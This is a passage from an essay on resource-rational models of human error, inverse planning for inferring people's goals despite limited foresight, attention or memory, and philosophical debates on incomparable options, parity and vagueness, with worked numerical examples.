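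The correction needs many samples to work. Suppose she can choose between a certain 27 and a gamble that pays 40 or 10 with equal probability, which averages 25. Because 40 is four times as large as 10, she imagines it 80% of the time. If she imagines just one outcome before deciding, she takes the gamble 80% of the time, although the certain payment is better. If the same amounts are losses, she imagines losing 40 and turns the gamble down 80% of the time, although the gamble now loses less on average. The Boltzmann formula can't produce either result, because at any positive β it makes the better option more likely to be chosen.

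*Of Black Swans and Tossed Coins* reports a similar pattern in two experiments. People who read about gambles are usually cautious with gains and bolder with losses, as in the disease problem. The pattern reversed when participants learned the payoffs by trying the gambles. Overweighting rare events couldn't explain the reversal, because both outcomes of each risky option were equally likely. The results instead suggested that people gave extreme outcomes too much weight.

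In *Rare and extreme outcomes in risky choice*, people who learned from experience behaved as if rare events were even rarer than they were. This underweighting was weaker when the rare event was also extreme, but it didn't disappear. So a model that only exaggerates extremes will wrongly predict that someone who has learned from experience overweights rare, extreme events.

People also distort the evidence they gather for themselves. In *The impact of distribution properties on sampling behavior*, participants who sampled from skewed distributions drew too many of the rare values, so the averages they saw were inaccurate. Their errors shrank when they could draw 20 values instead of 10.

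### Looking only one step ahead

The computation needed for planning grows quickly with the number of steps considered. A driver with three choices at each of ten junctions has 59,049 possible routes to compare, but only nine if she looks just two junctions ahead.

Suppose a person is choosing between two options. The first gains her 3 now and loses her 5 later, while the second loses her 1 now and gains her 4 later. If she looks one step ahead, she takes the first and ends up with −2. If she looks two steps ahead, she takes the second and ends up with 3, so the extra step is worth 5. But if only one decision in ten is like this, and looking further makes no difference in the other nine, the extra step is worth only 0.5 on average. If the effort of looking further is equivalent to losing 1, she is right never to do it. She then chooses wrongly in every decision like this one, always in favour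 of the immediate reward.

Her behaviour could easily be mistaken for impatience. If somebody pointed out what lay at the end of the first road, she would change her mind if she had not looked that far ahead, but might not if she were impatient.

Frederick Callaway and colleagues studied planning in 2018 by hiding the rewards along several paths, so that people had to click to see them. The clicks showed which consequences each person had considered before moving. Lieder and Griffiths report that people achieved about 86% of the best possible trade-off between the quality of their decisions and the time they spent, but that their planning steps agreed with the best strategy only about 55% of the time. People planned efficiently, but knowing the best strategy may not reveal exactly what they will overlook, because many different ways of planning can be nearly as good.

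How far ahead people plan also depends on how much time they have. In a 2016 experiment by Mehdi Keramati and colleagues, people combined planning with habit, and the balance changed with how long they had to decide.

### Leaving things out of the picture

A person can also save effort by planning with a simplified picture of the task. *People construct simplified mental representations to plan* (Ho, Abel and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of someone pulling a coffee table across a living room. If her mental picture includes the table but not the couch behind her, she backs into the couch while following a plan that looked perfect.

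Ho and colleagues define the value of a mental picture as

U(plan made with the picture) − number of things in the picture.

U measures how the plan works out in the real room. In the mazes used in the experiments, each step carries a penalty of 1, and so does each obstacle included in the picture. It is therefore worth including an obstacle that would make her waste four steps if she ignored it, but not one that would never get in her way.

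In the first experiment, 161 people moved a dot through 12 mazes, each with seven obstacles. After each maze, they rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. The researchers' model had calculated which obstacles belonged in the best mental picture, and people were generally more aware of those. In a second experiment, 78 people saw the obstacles only before they started moving. Afterwards they saw two possible obstacles and had to say which one had been in the maze. They were better at remembering obstacles that mattered for planning, including some far from the best route.

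Ho and colleagues also tested whether people simply remembered what caught their eye or what they passed on the way. They showed 88 other people the same patterns for the same length of time but gave them a task that required no planning. Another 80 people followed a trail of breadcrumbs along routes that the original participants had taken. After allowing for what these two groups remembered, the model still helped to explain what the planners remembered. It also still helped when tested against ten alternative explanations, such as an obstacle's distance from the goal.

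These experiments measured attention and memory, so they don't show that people bumped into obstacles because they had left them out of their mental picture. They also don't explain how people find a good picture. The model makes a full plan for each of the 128 combinations of seven obstacles, which is far more work than planning once with all seven included. Ho and colleagues say they are describing the best solution, not the mental process that leads to it.

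Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, show how an incomplete picture of a situation could lead to systematic errors. They simulated drivers on a road with two patches of ice, where a car skids to one side with probability 0.4. The best plan avoids both patches. A driver with a moderate tendency to ignore ice crosses the first patch but avoids the second, which is more dangerous. A driver with a strong tendency crosses both and risks hitting parked cars, even though she doesn't want to hit them, because her plan doesn't account for skidding.

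### Can a cost explain anything?

If modellers can freely choose how much effort they assume thinking takes, they risk being able to explain any mistake. If someone plans badly, they can say that planning takes her a lot of effort. Lieder and Griffiths even recommend revising the assumed mental operations and the effort these take when predictions fail, then deriving the best procedure again. They describe resource rationality as a method for building models and say it is too early to know how resource-rational people are.

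The theory is easier to test when the prediction comes before the evidence. Ho and colleagues registered their predictions in advance, and Lieder's program found its strategy for choosing bets before anyone had looked for it in people. If the penalty for thinking is fixed, people should think more when more depends on the answer, so changing the stakes is another good test. The finding that people watch the moving dots for too long is also useful, because it counts against at least one version of the theory.

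Even an accurate model of this kind doesn't determine the scale of a person's utilities, and neither does the Boltzmann formula. A woman who chooses between two jobs after a moment's thought may not care much which one she gets, or she may care a great deal but find comparing them exhausting.

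## Do resource-rational models recover people's goals better?

In a computer game, a player wants a red gem behind two locked doors, and each key works only once. She uses her only key on the first door without first collecting two other keys, and gets stuck at the second. A yellow gem elsewhere in the maze needs no key.

Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, scripted these moves and showed them to 18 people. As soon as the first door opened, they concluded she wanted the red gem, although they could see she would never reach it. At the same moment, a Boltzmann model of the player assigned less probability to red and more to yellow.

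The Boltzmann model goes wrong because it assumes that the person knows how every move will turn out and errs only by sometimes picking a worse one. On that assumption, opening the door would be a disastrous mistake for someone who wanted the red gem, but only a short detour for someone who wanted the yellow one.

### Inferring the goal and the limit together

Inverse planning means working backwards from a person's actions to her goal, using a model of how people plan. If her planning is limited, an observer doesn't know how far ahead she looks. He can treat this limit as another unknown and infer it along with the goal:

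P(goal, limit | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(limit) × P(actions | goal, limit),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Adding up the results for every possible limit gives the probability of each goal.

Suppose that red and yellow seem equally likely at first, and that one player in five looks no further than the next door. A short-sighted player who wants red opens the door 90% of the time. A far-sighted player who wants red does so only 2% of the time, by accident. Players who want yellow open it 5% of the time, however far they look. The chance that someone who wants red opens the door is then

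0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 0.196,

compared with 0.05 for someone who wants yellow. When the door opens, the probability that she wants red rises from 50% to 80%, and the probability that she is short-sighted rises from 20% to 77%. An observer who assumed that every player was far-sighted would instead lower the probability of red to 29%.

A helper needs both conclusions. It might fetch her the gem if it knew only her goal, but it would also need to know that she is short-sighted to warn her about the second door before she uses the key.

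### A planner that stops early

Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues implemented this idea as a program in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (2020). The program models a player who considers possible future positions one at a time, favouring those that seem closest to the goal. After a limited number of positions, the player stops searching, follows the partial plan to its end and then plans again. The limit varies at random and averages 38 positions with the paper's usual settings.

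In the gem mazes, the modelled player judges closeness by distance alone and ignores locked doors. This explains the wasted key, because going through the first door seems to bring her closer to the gem. The model still uses the Boltzmann formula, but to choose which position the player considers next rather than which move she makes.

To infer a goal, the program keeps a large collection of guesses, each pairing a goal with a partial plan. Whenever the player moves, the program drops guesses that predicted a different move and extends plans that have run out. It doesn't have to work out the best plan for every goal in advance. In the gem mazes, it took about 3 seconds to prepare, whereas a Boltzmann program took 55 minutes.

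Zhi-Xuan and colleagues tested the program on simulated players in four tasks: driving a taxi, collecting gems, stacking lettered blocks into words, and attacking computer servers. They compared it with two Boltzmann programs. One calculated the value of randomly chosen positions, and in two tasks it did no better than guessing because it ran out of computing time. The other was given the positions the player would pass through, which made the calculation manageable, but this information wouldn't be available in real use. The table shows how often the goal each program rated most likely was correct three-quarters of the way through.

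| Task | Possible goals | Bounded planner | Boltzmann, random positions | Boltzmann, positions known in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxi | 3 | 67% | 92% | 86% |
| Gems | 3 | 74% | 33% | 80% |
| Words | 5 | 91% | 56% | 96% |
| Server attacks | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

When the Boltzmann programs could do the calculation, they identified the goal at least as accurately as the bounded planner at this stage, but the bounded planner often identified it sooner. In the gem mazes, it was correct 74% of the time after a quarter of the moves, compared with 44% for the Boltzmann program with access to the positions. It also gave the true goal a higher probability than either alternative in every task except the taxi.

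The bounded planner's clearest advantage in these tests is speed. The comparison favours it in one respect, because the same planner, with the same settings, generated all the imperfect routes. When the simulated players gave up planning much sooner than the program assumed, the program's accuracy in the gem mazes fell from 73% to 53%.

### Finding the limit without finding the goal

Simulated players have known goals and known limits, so researchers can check both inferences. Much of the later work checks only the limit.

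Jacob, Gupta and Andreas (2023), in *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets*, inferred how many steps ahead five simulated walkers looked in a maze with five exits. They used a planning method that can stop at any point and still give an answer, so computing a 20-step plan also produces the shorter plans. The program could therefore test every limit using only the computation needed for the longest. It recovered limits of 1, 2, 5, 10 and 20 steps almost perfectly and predicted 44% of the walkers' moves, compared with 20% for a Boltzmann model. Jacob and colleagues attribute the remaining errors to the values the program inferred for the exits, meaning that it recovered the walkers' goals less well than their limits.

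Memory can be limited too. *More Than Irrational* (Zhu, Katt and Kaski, 2025) simulates a walker who sees an object in one room and must then go to the place that holds the same object. At each step, she may forget what she saw. Walkers with a 40% chance of forgetting took several looks, those with a 70% chance went back to check, and those with no memory guessed without looking. After 100 steps, the program's estimate of the chance of forgetting was off by less than 0.01 on average.

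A simulated assistant then used these estimates to choose how to help. It mostly left walkers with good memories alone, reminded moderately forgetful ones what they had seen, and told the most forgetful ones where to go. The researchers had built what the walkers wanted into the program, though, so nobody had to infer it.

Banerjee and colleagues similarly tried to infer drivers' attention biases, using 125 trips by each of 1,000 simulated drivers. They could tell how strongly a driver tended to ignore ice or traffic cones, but not parked cars, because hitting a parked car is so bad that most drivers watch for parked cars whatever their biases.

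They also tested whether a strange goal could produce the same behaviour as inattention. They gave a standard inverse reinforcement learning program the drivers' true rewards and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. The program still couldn't reproduce the inattentive drivers' behaviour. The driver it produced was more erratic, sometimes missed the destination and largely avoided one of two icy patches that the original drivers had crossed about equally often. So a mistake and an unusual taste can lead to different behaviour, at least when the modeller restricts which tastes are possible. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that without such restrictions, some combination of reward and planner will always fit the behaviour.

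In one simulation, a bounded model recovers a person's goal where a standard model infers the opposite preference. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Ho and colleagues, 2023) describes a woman who prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she could reach through a building, but she doesn't know the building is unlocked. She goes to the restaurant, and an observer who assumes she knows every route concludes that she prefers the restaurant.

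In their simulated version, a walker prefers a pink square to a yellow one but doesn't realise that she can walk through certain gaps. In one maze she can reach the pink square without using a gap, and she goes there. In two others she can't, so she goes to the yellow square. A model that assumes she understands the gaps must treat two choices as errors if she prefers pink but only one if she prefers yellow, so it infers with high confidence that she prefers yellow. A model that also infers whether she understands the gaps can explain all three choices, and it correctly infers that she prefers pink.

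### What onlookers make of mistakes

Rane and colleagues gave the same routes to 100 people and asked what the walker preferred and whether she knew about the gaps. People's answers were much closer to those of the model that inferred both.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues had earlier asked eight people to guess players' goals on ten routes, six of which included detours or failures. People's guesses correlated at 0.89 with the bounded planner's estimates and at 0.51 with the Boltzmann program's. On one route, the player headed towards the yellow gem, then turned back for a key she needed to reach the blue one. People changed their guesses when she turned back, but the Boltzmann program still rated yellow more likely, because it assumes random errors that make it fairly likely for someone to undo a good move by accident.

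Alanqary and colleagues extended the model to include slips, such as dropping a block in the wrong place, and confusion about the goal. One player who meant to spell "pear" stacked the letters as "paer". Onlookers recognised the misspelling, but the Boltzmann model rated "reap" as the more likely goal because it takes fewer moves to reach from there. The extended model's inferences correlated with people's at 0.87 in the gem mazes and 0.86 in the word task.

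The Boltzmann model did slightly better than the extended model in the gem mazes when the player's only mistakes were a few stray steps. It also did well in the word task when a planning failure took only one or two moves to correct, since a short detour looks much the same whether it comes from poor planning or a slip.

These experiments are good evidence that people allow for limited planning when they judge each other. They are weaker evidence about how to recover goals, because researchers designed or simulated the moves that the onlookers judged. If real players make different kinds of mistakes, a program could agree perfectly with onlookers and be wrong about the players' goals in the same way.

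### Tests on people's own actions

The most useful test would compare the two kinds of model on real people whose goals we know. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues made a start by recording five people who each played 30 rounds of the gem and word tasks. Three-quarters of the way through a round, their program identified the right goal 79% of the time in the gem mazes and 73% in the word task. These results show that the method works on human players, but they don't show that it works better than a Boltzmann model.

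Jacob and colleagues made that comparison using 948 games in which a speaker describes one of three colours and a listener tries to pick it out. A speaker may call a purplish colour "blue" if another colour on the screen is more obviously purple. Here, the speaker's limit is how many rounds of reasoning she does about what the listener will think. We know what she was trying to convey because the game told her which colour to describe.

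Jacob and colleagues also modelled chess players. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) modelled 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking cars in a driving game. The table shows how often the models' predictions were correct.

| Task | Prediction | Bounded model | Comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|
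| Colours, players grouped by skill | Colour the speaker meant | 84.0% | 83.9% |
| Colours, rounds grouped by difficulty | Colour the speaker meant | 82.7% | 83.5% |
| Chess, players grouped by rating | Next move | 44.2% | 43.8% |
| Crossing a road | Next action | 64.7% | 54.9% |
| Overtaking | Next action | 71.8% | 62.9% |

For the colours, the bounded model recovered what speakers meant essentially no better than a Boltzmann model with one round of reasoning. There was little room for improvement, since even a model that interpreted every word literally was right 83.3% of the time.

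Both models assume that the players want to win, so the chess result is about their moves and not their goals. The comparison model also searched ahead, but differed in which setting was fitted to each group of players. The inferred amount of search rose with the players' ratings, the strength of their opponents and the time they had for each move, as we would expect if it measured how much people think.

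Kim and colleagues' model contains several planners that look different distances ahead but share one reward function. Another program sets each planner's weight in each situation. The model beat standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumes unlimited foresight, by 9 to 10 percentage points. Part of that gain came from letting foresight change from moment to moment. When the weights stayed fixed throughout an episode, accuracy was 61.7% for crossing the road and 67.5% for overtaking.

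The new model predicted people's actions better than the standard method did, but the goals it inferred were not noticeably different. Its inferred rewards had correlations of 0.75 and 0.86 with those from the standard method, while separate training runs of the same method had correlations between 0.80 and 0.88 with each other. So there is no sign yet that the new model gives a better account of what people want. A program that copied people's behaviour without inferring any reward made the best predictions, at 68.9% and 79.4%, but it would be no use to someone who wanted help avoiding her usual mistakes.

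### A small preference or expensive thinking?

Suppose a woman picks the better of two jobs 88% of the time, so the natural logarithm of her odds is about 2. In the information-cost model, these log-odds equal the gap in utility between the jobs divided by the model's penalty on thinking. A gap of 2 with a penalty of 1 fits her choices, and so does a gap of 1 with a penalty of 0.5.

We can tell the two explanations apart by changing the stakes by a known amount. Suppose we add a bonus to the better job that we know is worth 1 to her. If the gap was 2, it is now 3, and she should choose the better job 95% of the time. If the gap was 1, it is now 2, but thinking takes her less effort under this explanation, so the log-odds rise to 4 and she should choose it 98% of the time. Doubling all the stakes wouldn't help, because the log-odds would be 4 under either explanation.

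This method requires us to know what the bonus is worth to her and to assume that the burden of each unit of thinking stays the same. It works equally well for finding β in the Boltzmann model, so it gives resource-rational models no advantage.

Response times can provide information that choices alone don't. In a common model of quick decisions, evidence for the better option builds up at an average rate proportional to the utility gap, with random fluctuations. The person decides when the balance of evidence reaches a threshold, which is higher when she is being more careful. Doubling the gap and halving the threshold leaves her choice probabilities unchanged, but she decides four times as fast. So if two decisions have the same choice probabilities, the faster one probably involves the larger gap. This inference requires the evidence to be equally easy to take in for both decisions. Someone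 may take longer over one pair of contracts because the print is smaller.

A resource-rational model can explain almost any behaviour if the modeller can adjust more than how much effort thinking takes. In Ortega and Braun's formula, the probability of choosing x is proportional to q(x) × exp(β × U(x)), where q is the person's habit and β is higher when thinking takes less effort. For any choice probabilities p and any utility function U, we can set q(x) proportional to p(x) × exp(−β × U(x)). The exponentials then cancel, and the formula reproduces p exactly.

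The woman in the earlier example values tea above coffee by 1 but, out of habit, has coffee 77% of the time. Her choices would look the same if she had no particular habit and valued coffee above tea by 1.2. A helper using the model could therefore bring her either drink, depending on the habit we assume.

Bates, Sims and Jacobs raised a related objection in *The importance of constraints on constraints*, one of the commentaries that *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published with Lieder and Griffiths's article. They argue that the approach doesn't limit what can count as a constraint, so models of different mental abilities often have nothing in common.

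The best reply is to measure people's planning limits separately from their goals. A researcher could measure how far ahead someone plans in mazes with known rewards, then hold that figure fixed when inferring the person's goals in other tasks. The chess result suggests that such measurements are possible, since the inferred amount of search rose with the time available. But Kim and colleagues found that foresight varies with the situation, so a figure from one task may not apply to another.

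### Mistakes that more thinking wouldn't fix

Some errors don't look like the result of saving effort. In *Can resources save rationality?*, another of the commentaries, Mandelbaum, Won, Gross and Firestone point to the size-weight illusion. If you lift two boxes of equal weight, the smaller one feels heavier, even though you expected the larger one to feel heavier. Someone who stopped thinking too early should end up too close to her expectation, but this error is in the opposite direction. In *Computational limits don't fully explain human cognitive limitations*, Davis and Marcus argue more broadly that limited computation is far from a complete explanation of people's failings.

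The same problem arises with goals. A smoker who wants to quit may fully understand the consequences of smoking and have thought about them for years. A model that attributes every mistake to limited thinking can explain her behaviour only if she values smoking or if we assume, without evidence, that thinking about cigarettes takes her a lot of effort.

Researchers disagree over whether resource rationality can separate mistakes from values. Armstrong and Mindermann doubted that anyone could make it work in practice. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* suggests that the approach may avoid the problem of many explanations fitting the same behaviour, because it predicts which mistakes people will make.

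The principle rules out some absurd explanations. If choosing what she likes most would take no more effort, someone who reliably chooses what she likes least is making poor use of limited thinking. But the principle doesn't rule out the explanation that people want to do exactly what they do, since someone who always gets what she wants is using her mind very well. The programs in the gem mazes don't reach this explanation because their designers gave them a short list of possible goals that doesn't include "spend a key and get stuck".

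The hopeful view is therefore most plausible when we already know roughly what people might want and can see that they are struggling to get it. It is less plausible for smoking, where the main question is which of two familiar goals reflects the person's values.

### Who chooses how to think?

Finding the best way to think can take a lot of effort. Suppose that, after allowing for her effort, a quick method of comparing flats leaves a woman 4 units better off and a careful method 5. If working out which method is better would take effort worth 2 units, she should use the quick one. An observer who assumed she had used the careful method would then misinterpret her choice.

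If she has ten such decisions to make, finding the careful method still uses up 2 units but now gains her 10. Lieder and Griffiths reply that evolution and learning have already done most of the search for good methods, and this argument is therefore stronger for tasks people repeat. We should expect a commuter to plan her route efficiently, but have less confidence that someone deciding whether to emigrate has found the best way to think about it.

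Zhi-Xuan et al., Alanqary et al. and Jacob et al. avoid the issue by using people's behaviour to estimate how much they plan, without assuming that this amount is optimal. These are models of bounded rationality, not full resource-rational models. This makes them harder to refute with evidence that people think inefficiently, but the models can't predict how much harder someone will think when the stakes rise unless the modeller adds an assumption.

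The observer inferring people's goals also has limited computing power. In a traffic scene with 15 other vehicles, a driver could attend to any of 32,768 combinations of them, and Banerjee and colleagues' method requires working out how well she would drive while attending to each combination. For their most realistic simulations, they considered only drivers who attend to one vehicle at a time. Kim and colleagues' model took at least four times as much computing time to train as the standard method.

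### One utility function, however limited the thinker

All the models in these tests give the person a single utility function. The player in the maze wants one gem from a list, and Kim and colleagues' planners all have the same reward, however far ahead they look. In these models, hesitation or self-contradiction can result from chance, a mistake or a limit on the person's thinking.

The person choosing between a risk of poverty in a democracy and security without political freedom might waver for months. A resource-rational model can explain this by treating the two lives as almost equal in utility, or by assuming that comparing them takes enormous effort. Either way, the two lives have utilities that she could compare if she thought for long enough. The model can't represent someone who has finished thinking and still has no ranking.

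## Can two options be neither better, worse nor equally good?

During the Second World War, a student of the philosopher Jean-Paul Sartre had to choose between going to England to join the Free French and staying at home to help his mother live. Wang (2025), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, supposes that the student could predict exactly how much he would contribute to the war and how much better off his mother would be if he stayed. The choice would still be hard, because the predictions wouldn't determine how much weight to give the war and how much to give his mother.

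If someone has thought a choice through and still ranks neither option above the other, they may have a preferential gap. But they may also be indifferent, or one option may be better and they don't know it.

### Different values, easy choices

The student has no common unit for his country's freedom and his mother's happiness, so these are incommensurable values. That alone doesn't stop him from ranking options. He would join the Free French if it meant leaving his mother for only one afternoon, and he would stay with her if his only job in England would be to polish a few boots.

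A preferential gap is a relation between two particular options, not between the values they serve. Wang points out that anyone can rank preventing the Holocaust above eating a piece of cake, though the two have little in common. In his other example, a shopper chooses between a bundle of three apples and four oranges and a bundle of one apple and seven oranges. Whether she is indifferent between them or has a preferential gap depends on her preferences, since apples and oranges differ in kind either way.

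One option might be neither better than, worse than nor equal to another even when only one value matters. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* mentions the philosopher Ruth Chang's example of John Stuart Mill, who thought that pleasures differ in quality as well as quantity. Someone who cared only about pleasure might still be unable to rank a long, dull pleasure against a short, exquisite one.

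Regret is also poor evidence that two options can't be ranked. James Griffin argued that people mistake irreplaceability for incommensurability. A diner who clearly prefers two scoops of vanilla to one of chocolate may still miss the chocolate, because no amount of vanilla replaces it.

### The small-improvement argument

Let A be joining the Free French and B be staying at home. Let A+ be the same as A, except that the student contributes slightly more to the war effort. The argument is as follows.

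1. He prefers neither A nor B to the other.
2. He prefers A+ to A.
3. He doesn't prefer A+ to B.
4. So he isn't indifferent between A and B.

If he were indifferent between A and B, he would prefer something to B whenever he preferred it to A. He prefers A+ to A, so he would prefer A+ to B, which contradicts premise 3. Hardly anyone disputes premise 2, so the argument depends on whether premises 1 and 3 can both be true.

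R. Duncan Luce, whose choice axiom led to the Boltzmann formula, published a version of this argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz made it famous among philosophers in 1986 with a choice between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and a slightly improved legal career still doesn't seem better than the musical one.

Raz's version is about which career is better, while the student's is about which option he prefers. A student might have no preference even though one option is better for him, or firmly prefer one even though neither is better.

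If the premises about the student are true, no utility function fits his preferences. Premise 1 requires U(A) = U(B), and premise 2 requires U(A+) > U(A). It follows that U(A+) > U(B), so the function ranks A+ above B when he doesn't. (Detecting this in an experiment is harder, because a noisy chooser may also seem to ignore a small improvement.)

### Several utility functions that must agree

Economists can use a set of utility functions to represent preferences with gaps. A person prefers one option to another if every function in the set ranks it at least as high and at least one ranks it higher. If the functions disagree about which option is better, she has a gap, meaning that she neither prefers one option nor considers them equally good.

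Suppose we score the student's options on what they do for his country and for his mother. Each utility function is a weighted sum,

U(option) = w × country + (1 − w) × mother,

and the set contains every function with a weight w between 0.4 and 0.6. Since U changes in a straight line as w changes, we need to check only the two ends.

| Option | Country | Mother | Utility if w = 0.4 | Utility if w = 0.6 |
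|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay (B) | 2 | 8 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Fight (A) | 8 | 2 | 4.4 | 5.6 |
| Fight, slightly better (A+) | 8.5 | 2 | 4.6 | 5.9 |
| Fight, much better | 12 | 2 | 6.0 | 8.0 |

All the functions rank A+ above A, but only some rank it above B. These are the preferences in the small-improvement argument. A large enough improvement still produces a preference, since every function ranks the last option above staying. If we vary only the country score of fighting, he has a gap when that score is between 6 and 11, and a preference otherwise.

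The range of weights we allow determines how often gaps arise. If we allowed every weight from 0 to 1, a person would be unable to rank any two options that were each better on one value, even if one option was preventing an atrocity and the other was eating cake.

Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that if we drop completeness from the axioms for gambles, a single utility function can still match every preference a person has. For the student, the function with w = 0.5 does this, but it gives A+ a utility of 5.25 and B a utility of 5, so it adds a preference he doesn't have. Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok proved in 2004 that a set of functions can represent the preferences exactly, gaps included, if the preferences satisfy independence and a suitable form of continuity. One gamble is then at least as good as another exactly when every function in the set gives it at least as much expected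 utility.

Now suppose the student must choose between two plans whose outcomes depend on a coin toss. Under plan X, he gets A+ if the coin lands heads and B+ if it lands tails, where B+ is staying at home with his mother slightly happier than in B. Under plan Y, he gets B on heads and A on tails. Whichever way the coin lands, he has no preference between the outcomes of X and Y. Yet if B+ scores 2 for his country and 8.5 for his mother, every function in the set gives X an expected utility of 5.25 and Y one of 5, so he must prefer X. Caspar Hare, who introduced this kind of problem in 2010, agrees that he should choose X, but philosophers remain divided.

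### Incomparable, or on a par?

A set of functions describes a gap without explaining it. Raz explains the gap by saying that the options are incomparable, meaning that no positive comparison holds between them. This fits the student's case well, because nothing seems to determine how much weight his mother's company should have relative to his country's freedom.

Raz also argues that some relationships depend on refusing to compare them with goods such as money. Most people would be indignant if a stranger offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Raz thinks that seeing companionship and money as incomparable is part of what makes someone capable of such companionship. He rejects the explanation that companionship is worth more than money, since then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. Chang objects that, on Raz's view, whether two things are comparable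 would depend on which social conventions a person has joined.

She mainly objects that people sometimes reason their way through a hard choice and conclude that they have most reason to take one option. *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* (Goodman, 2021) sets out her argument that this makes no sense if the options are incomparable, because there would be no basis for a rational choice. Raz replies that the student has good reasons for each option, so either choice is rational. Amartya Sen similarly holds that a justified choice need only be no worse than any alternative. These replies explain why the student may choose either option, but not how he could work out that he ought to go.

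Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, proposes that the options are comparable in a fourth way, which she calls parity. She compares Mozart's creativity with Michelangelo's. Neither seems more creative, and their fields are too different for them to be equal. She then imagines a sequence of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the last, that starts with Michelangelo and ends with someone clearly less creative than Mozart, and so comparable with him. Chang thinks that a small difference of one kind can't make two comparable things incomparable, so the sculptor just above the last one is comparable with Mozart too, and so on up to Michelangelo. If Michelangelo is comparable with Mozart but neither better, worse nor equal, some fourth relation must hold between them.

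Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "is comparable with". The same reasoning would prove that a single grain of sand is a heap, since removing one grain from a heap always seems to leave a heap. Chang anticipated this objection, but I think it weakens her argument considerably. In the student's table, fighting becomes worse than staying as soon as its country score falls to 6. Such a sharp boundary is hard to believe, but treating the boundary as vague would solve that problem just as well as parity would.

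Parity is also not transitive. In Goodman's example, apple pie with whipped cream is on a par with lemon sorbet, and the sorbet is on a par with plain apple pie, yet the pie with cream is better than the pie without. So we can't represent parity by giving each option a range of numbers and treating overlapping ranges as ties. In the table, the ranges for A (4.4 to 5.6) and A+ (4.6 to 5.9) overlap, although A+ is plainly better. Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that no interval representation is compatible with parity.

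### Vague, or unknown?

John Broome and others think that "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. Some men are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, and counting their hairs wouldn't settle it. This view assumes little, because everyone already accepts that words can be vague. It also explains why slightly improving one option needn't make it clearly better than the other, just as one extra hair doesn't usually turn a borderline case into a clear one. Nicolas Espinoza argued in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that the argument can't distinguish incomparability from this kind of indeterminacy.

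Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. He relies on a collapsing principle: if it is false that B is better than A, but not false that A is better than B, then A is better. Suppose a zone of incomparable options had a blurred edge. At the upper edge, it would be false that staying is better and unclear whether fighting is. By the principle, fighting would be better, so the edge would be sharp, which contradicts the assumption. Broome concludes that every case in the zone must be vague.

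In *The case for comparability*, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022) reject the principle, although they agree that such choices involve vagueness. They imagine a sculptor soldering a bronze crown onto a bronze statue, when it is still unclear whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze is certainly not heavier than the statue, and it is unclear whether the statue is heavier, so the principle implies that the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. Only some of the crown would then be part of the statue, which is absurd.

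This counterexample defeats Broome's proof, but vagueness could still explain the student's case. The main objection, from Chang, is that we can settle a borderline case of baldness by simply deciding to call the man bald, whereas if the student decided to call fighting better, he would still have to ask whether it was. Dorr and colleagues reply that judgements about good careers are vague too, since adding one cent to a career's pay never seems to turn it from bad to good, although adding enough cents would. Yet we can't settle whether a borderline career is good just by deciding to call it good, and the student can't settle his choice that way either. I find this reply persuasive.

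The remaining explanation is that one option is better, or they are exactly equal, but the student doesn't know which. This is true of many hard choices. An investor finds it hard to choose between two shares because she doesn't know which will rise. Someone who can't decide whether to give to Save the Children or Greenpeace may be unsure what matters more.

Chang replies that a diner who has tried both the pie and the sorbet, and cares only about how they taste to her, knows everything relevant. Yet she may rank neither above the other, and adding cream to the pie may not change that. A defender of the ignorance explanation could answer that people don't always know exactly how much they enjoy things, which seems true of flavours as different as these.

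Suppose the student thinks fighting is equally likely to be 10 units better or 10 units worse than staying. A 1-unit improvement makes fighting either 11 units better or 9 units worse, which is 1 unit better on average. If he maximises expected utility, he should choose A+ over B. Ignorance can explain why he doesn't judge A+ to be better, but not why he isn't inclined to choose it, unless he also can't assign probabilities to the possibilities.

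### The case for full comparability

Dorr and colleagues argue from the grammar of comparison that no options are incomparable. If Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we immediately infer that Kyle's is better. That inference would fail if the papers could be incomparable, because then Taylor's could be not as good as Kyle's without Kyle's being better. People make the same inference with "healthier", "funnier" and even invented adjectives.

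Their other main argument relies on what they call Strong Monotonicity, the principle that anything good is better than anything that isn't good. Take Raz's two careers, one as a clarinettist and one in law. If a clarinettist's career is incomparable with some legal career both before and after a $10 raise, we should be able to find a similar legal career for any other $10 raise. We can then link a bad musical career to a good one through a long chain in which each career is incomparable with the next. Somewhere in the chain, a good career must be next to one that isn't good. By Strong Monotonicity the good one is better, so the two aren't incomparable.

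They add that philosophers who defend gaps rarely say outright that neither option is better, but instead say that we "might claim" it or that there is no precise truth, as people do when a word is vague. They think that one career is better or the two are equal, but the vagueness of "better" stops us from saying which.

*In defense of value incomparability* (Risberg and Carlsson, 2024) replies to the arguments from Strong Monotonicity against incomparability. The student's table shows one way the principle could fail. Suppose an option is good if and only if every utility function gives it more than 4.5. Then A+ is good, because its lowest score is 4.6, and B isn't, because its lowest is 4.4. Yet some of the functions rank A+ higher and others rank B higher. This is a coherent way to use "good", though anyone who adopts it must explain why "this career is good and that one isn't, so this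 one is better" sounds undeniable.

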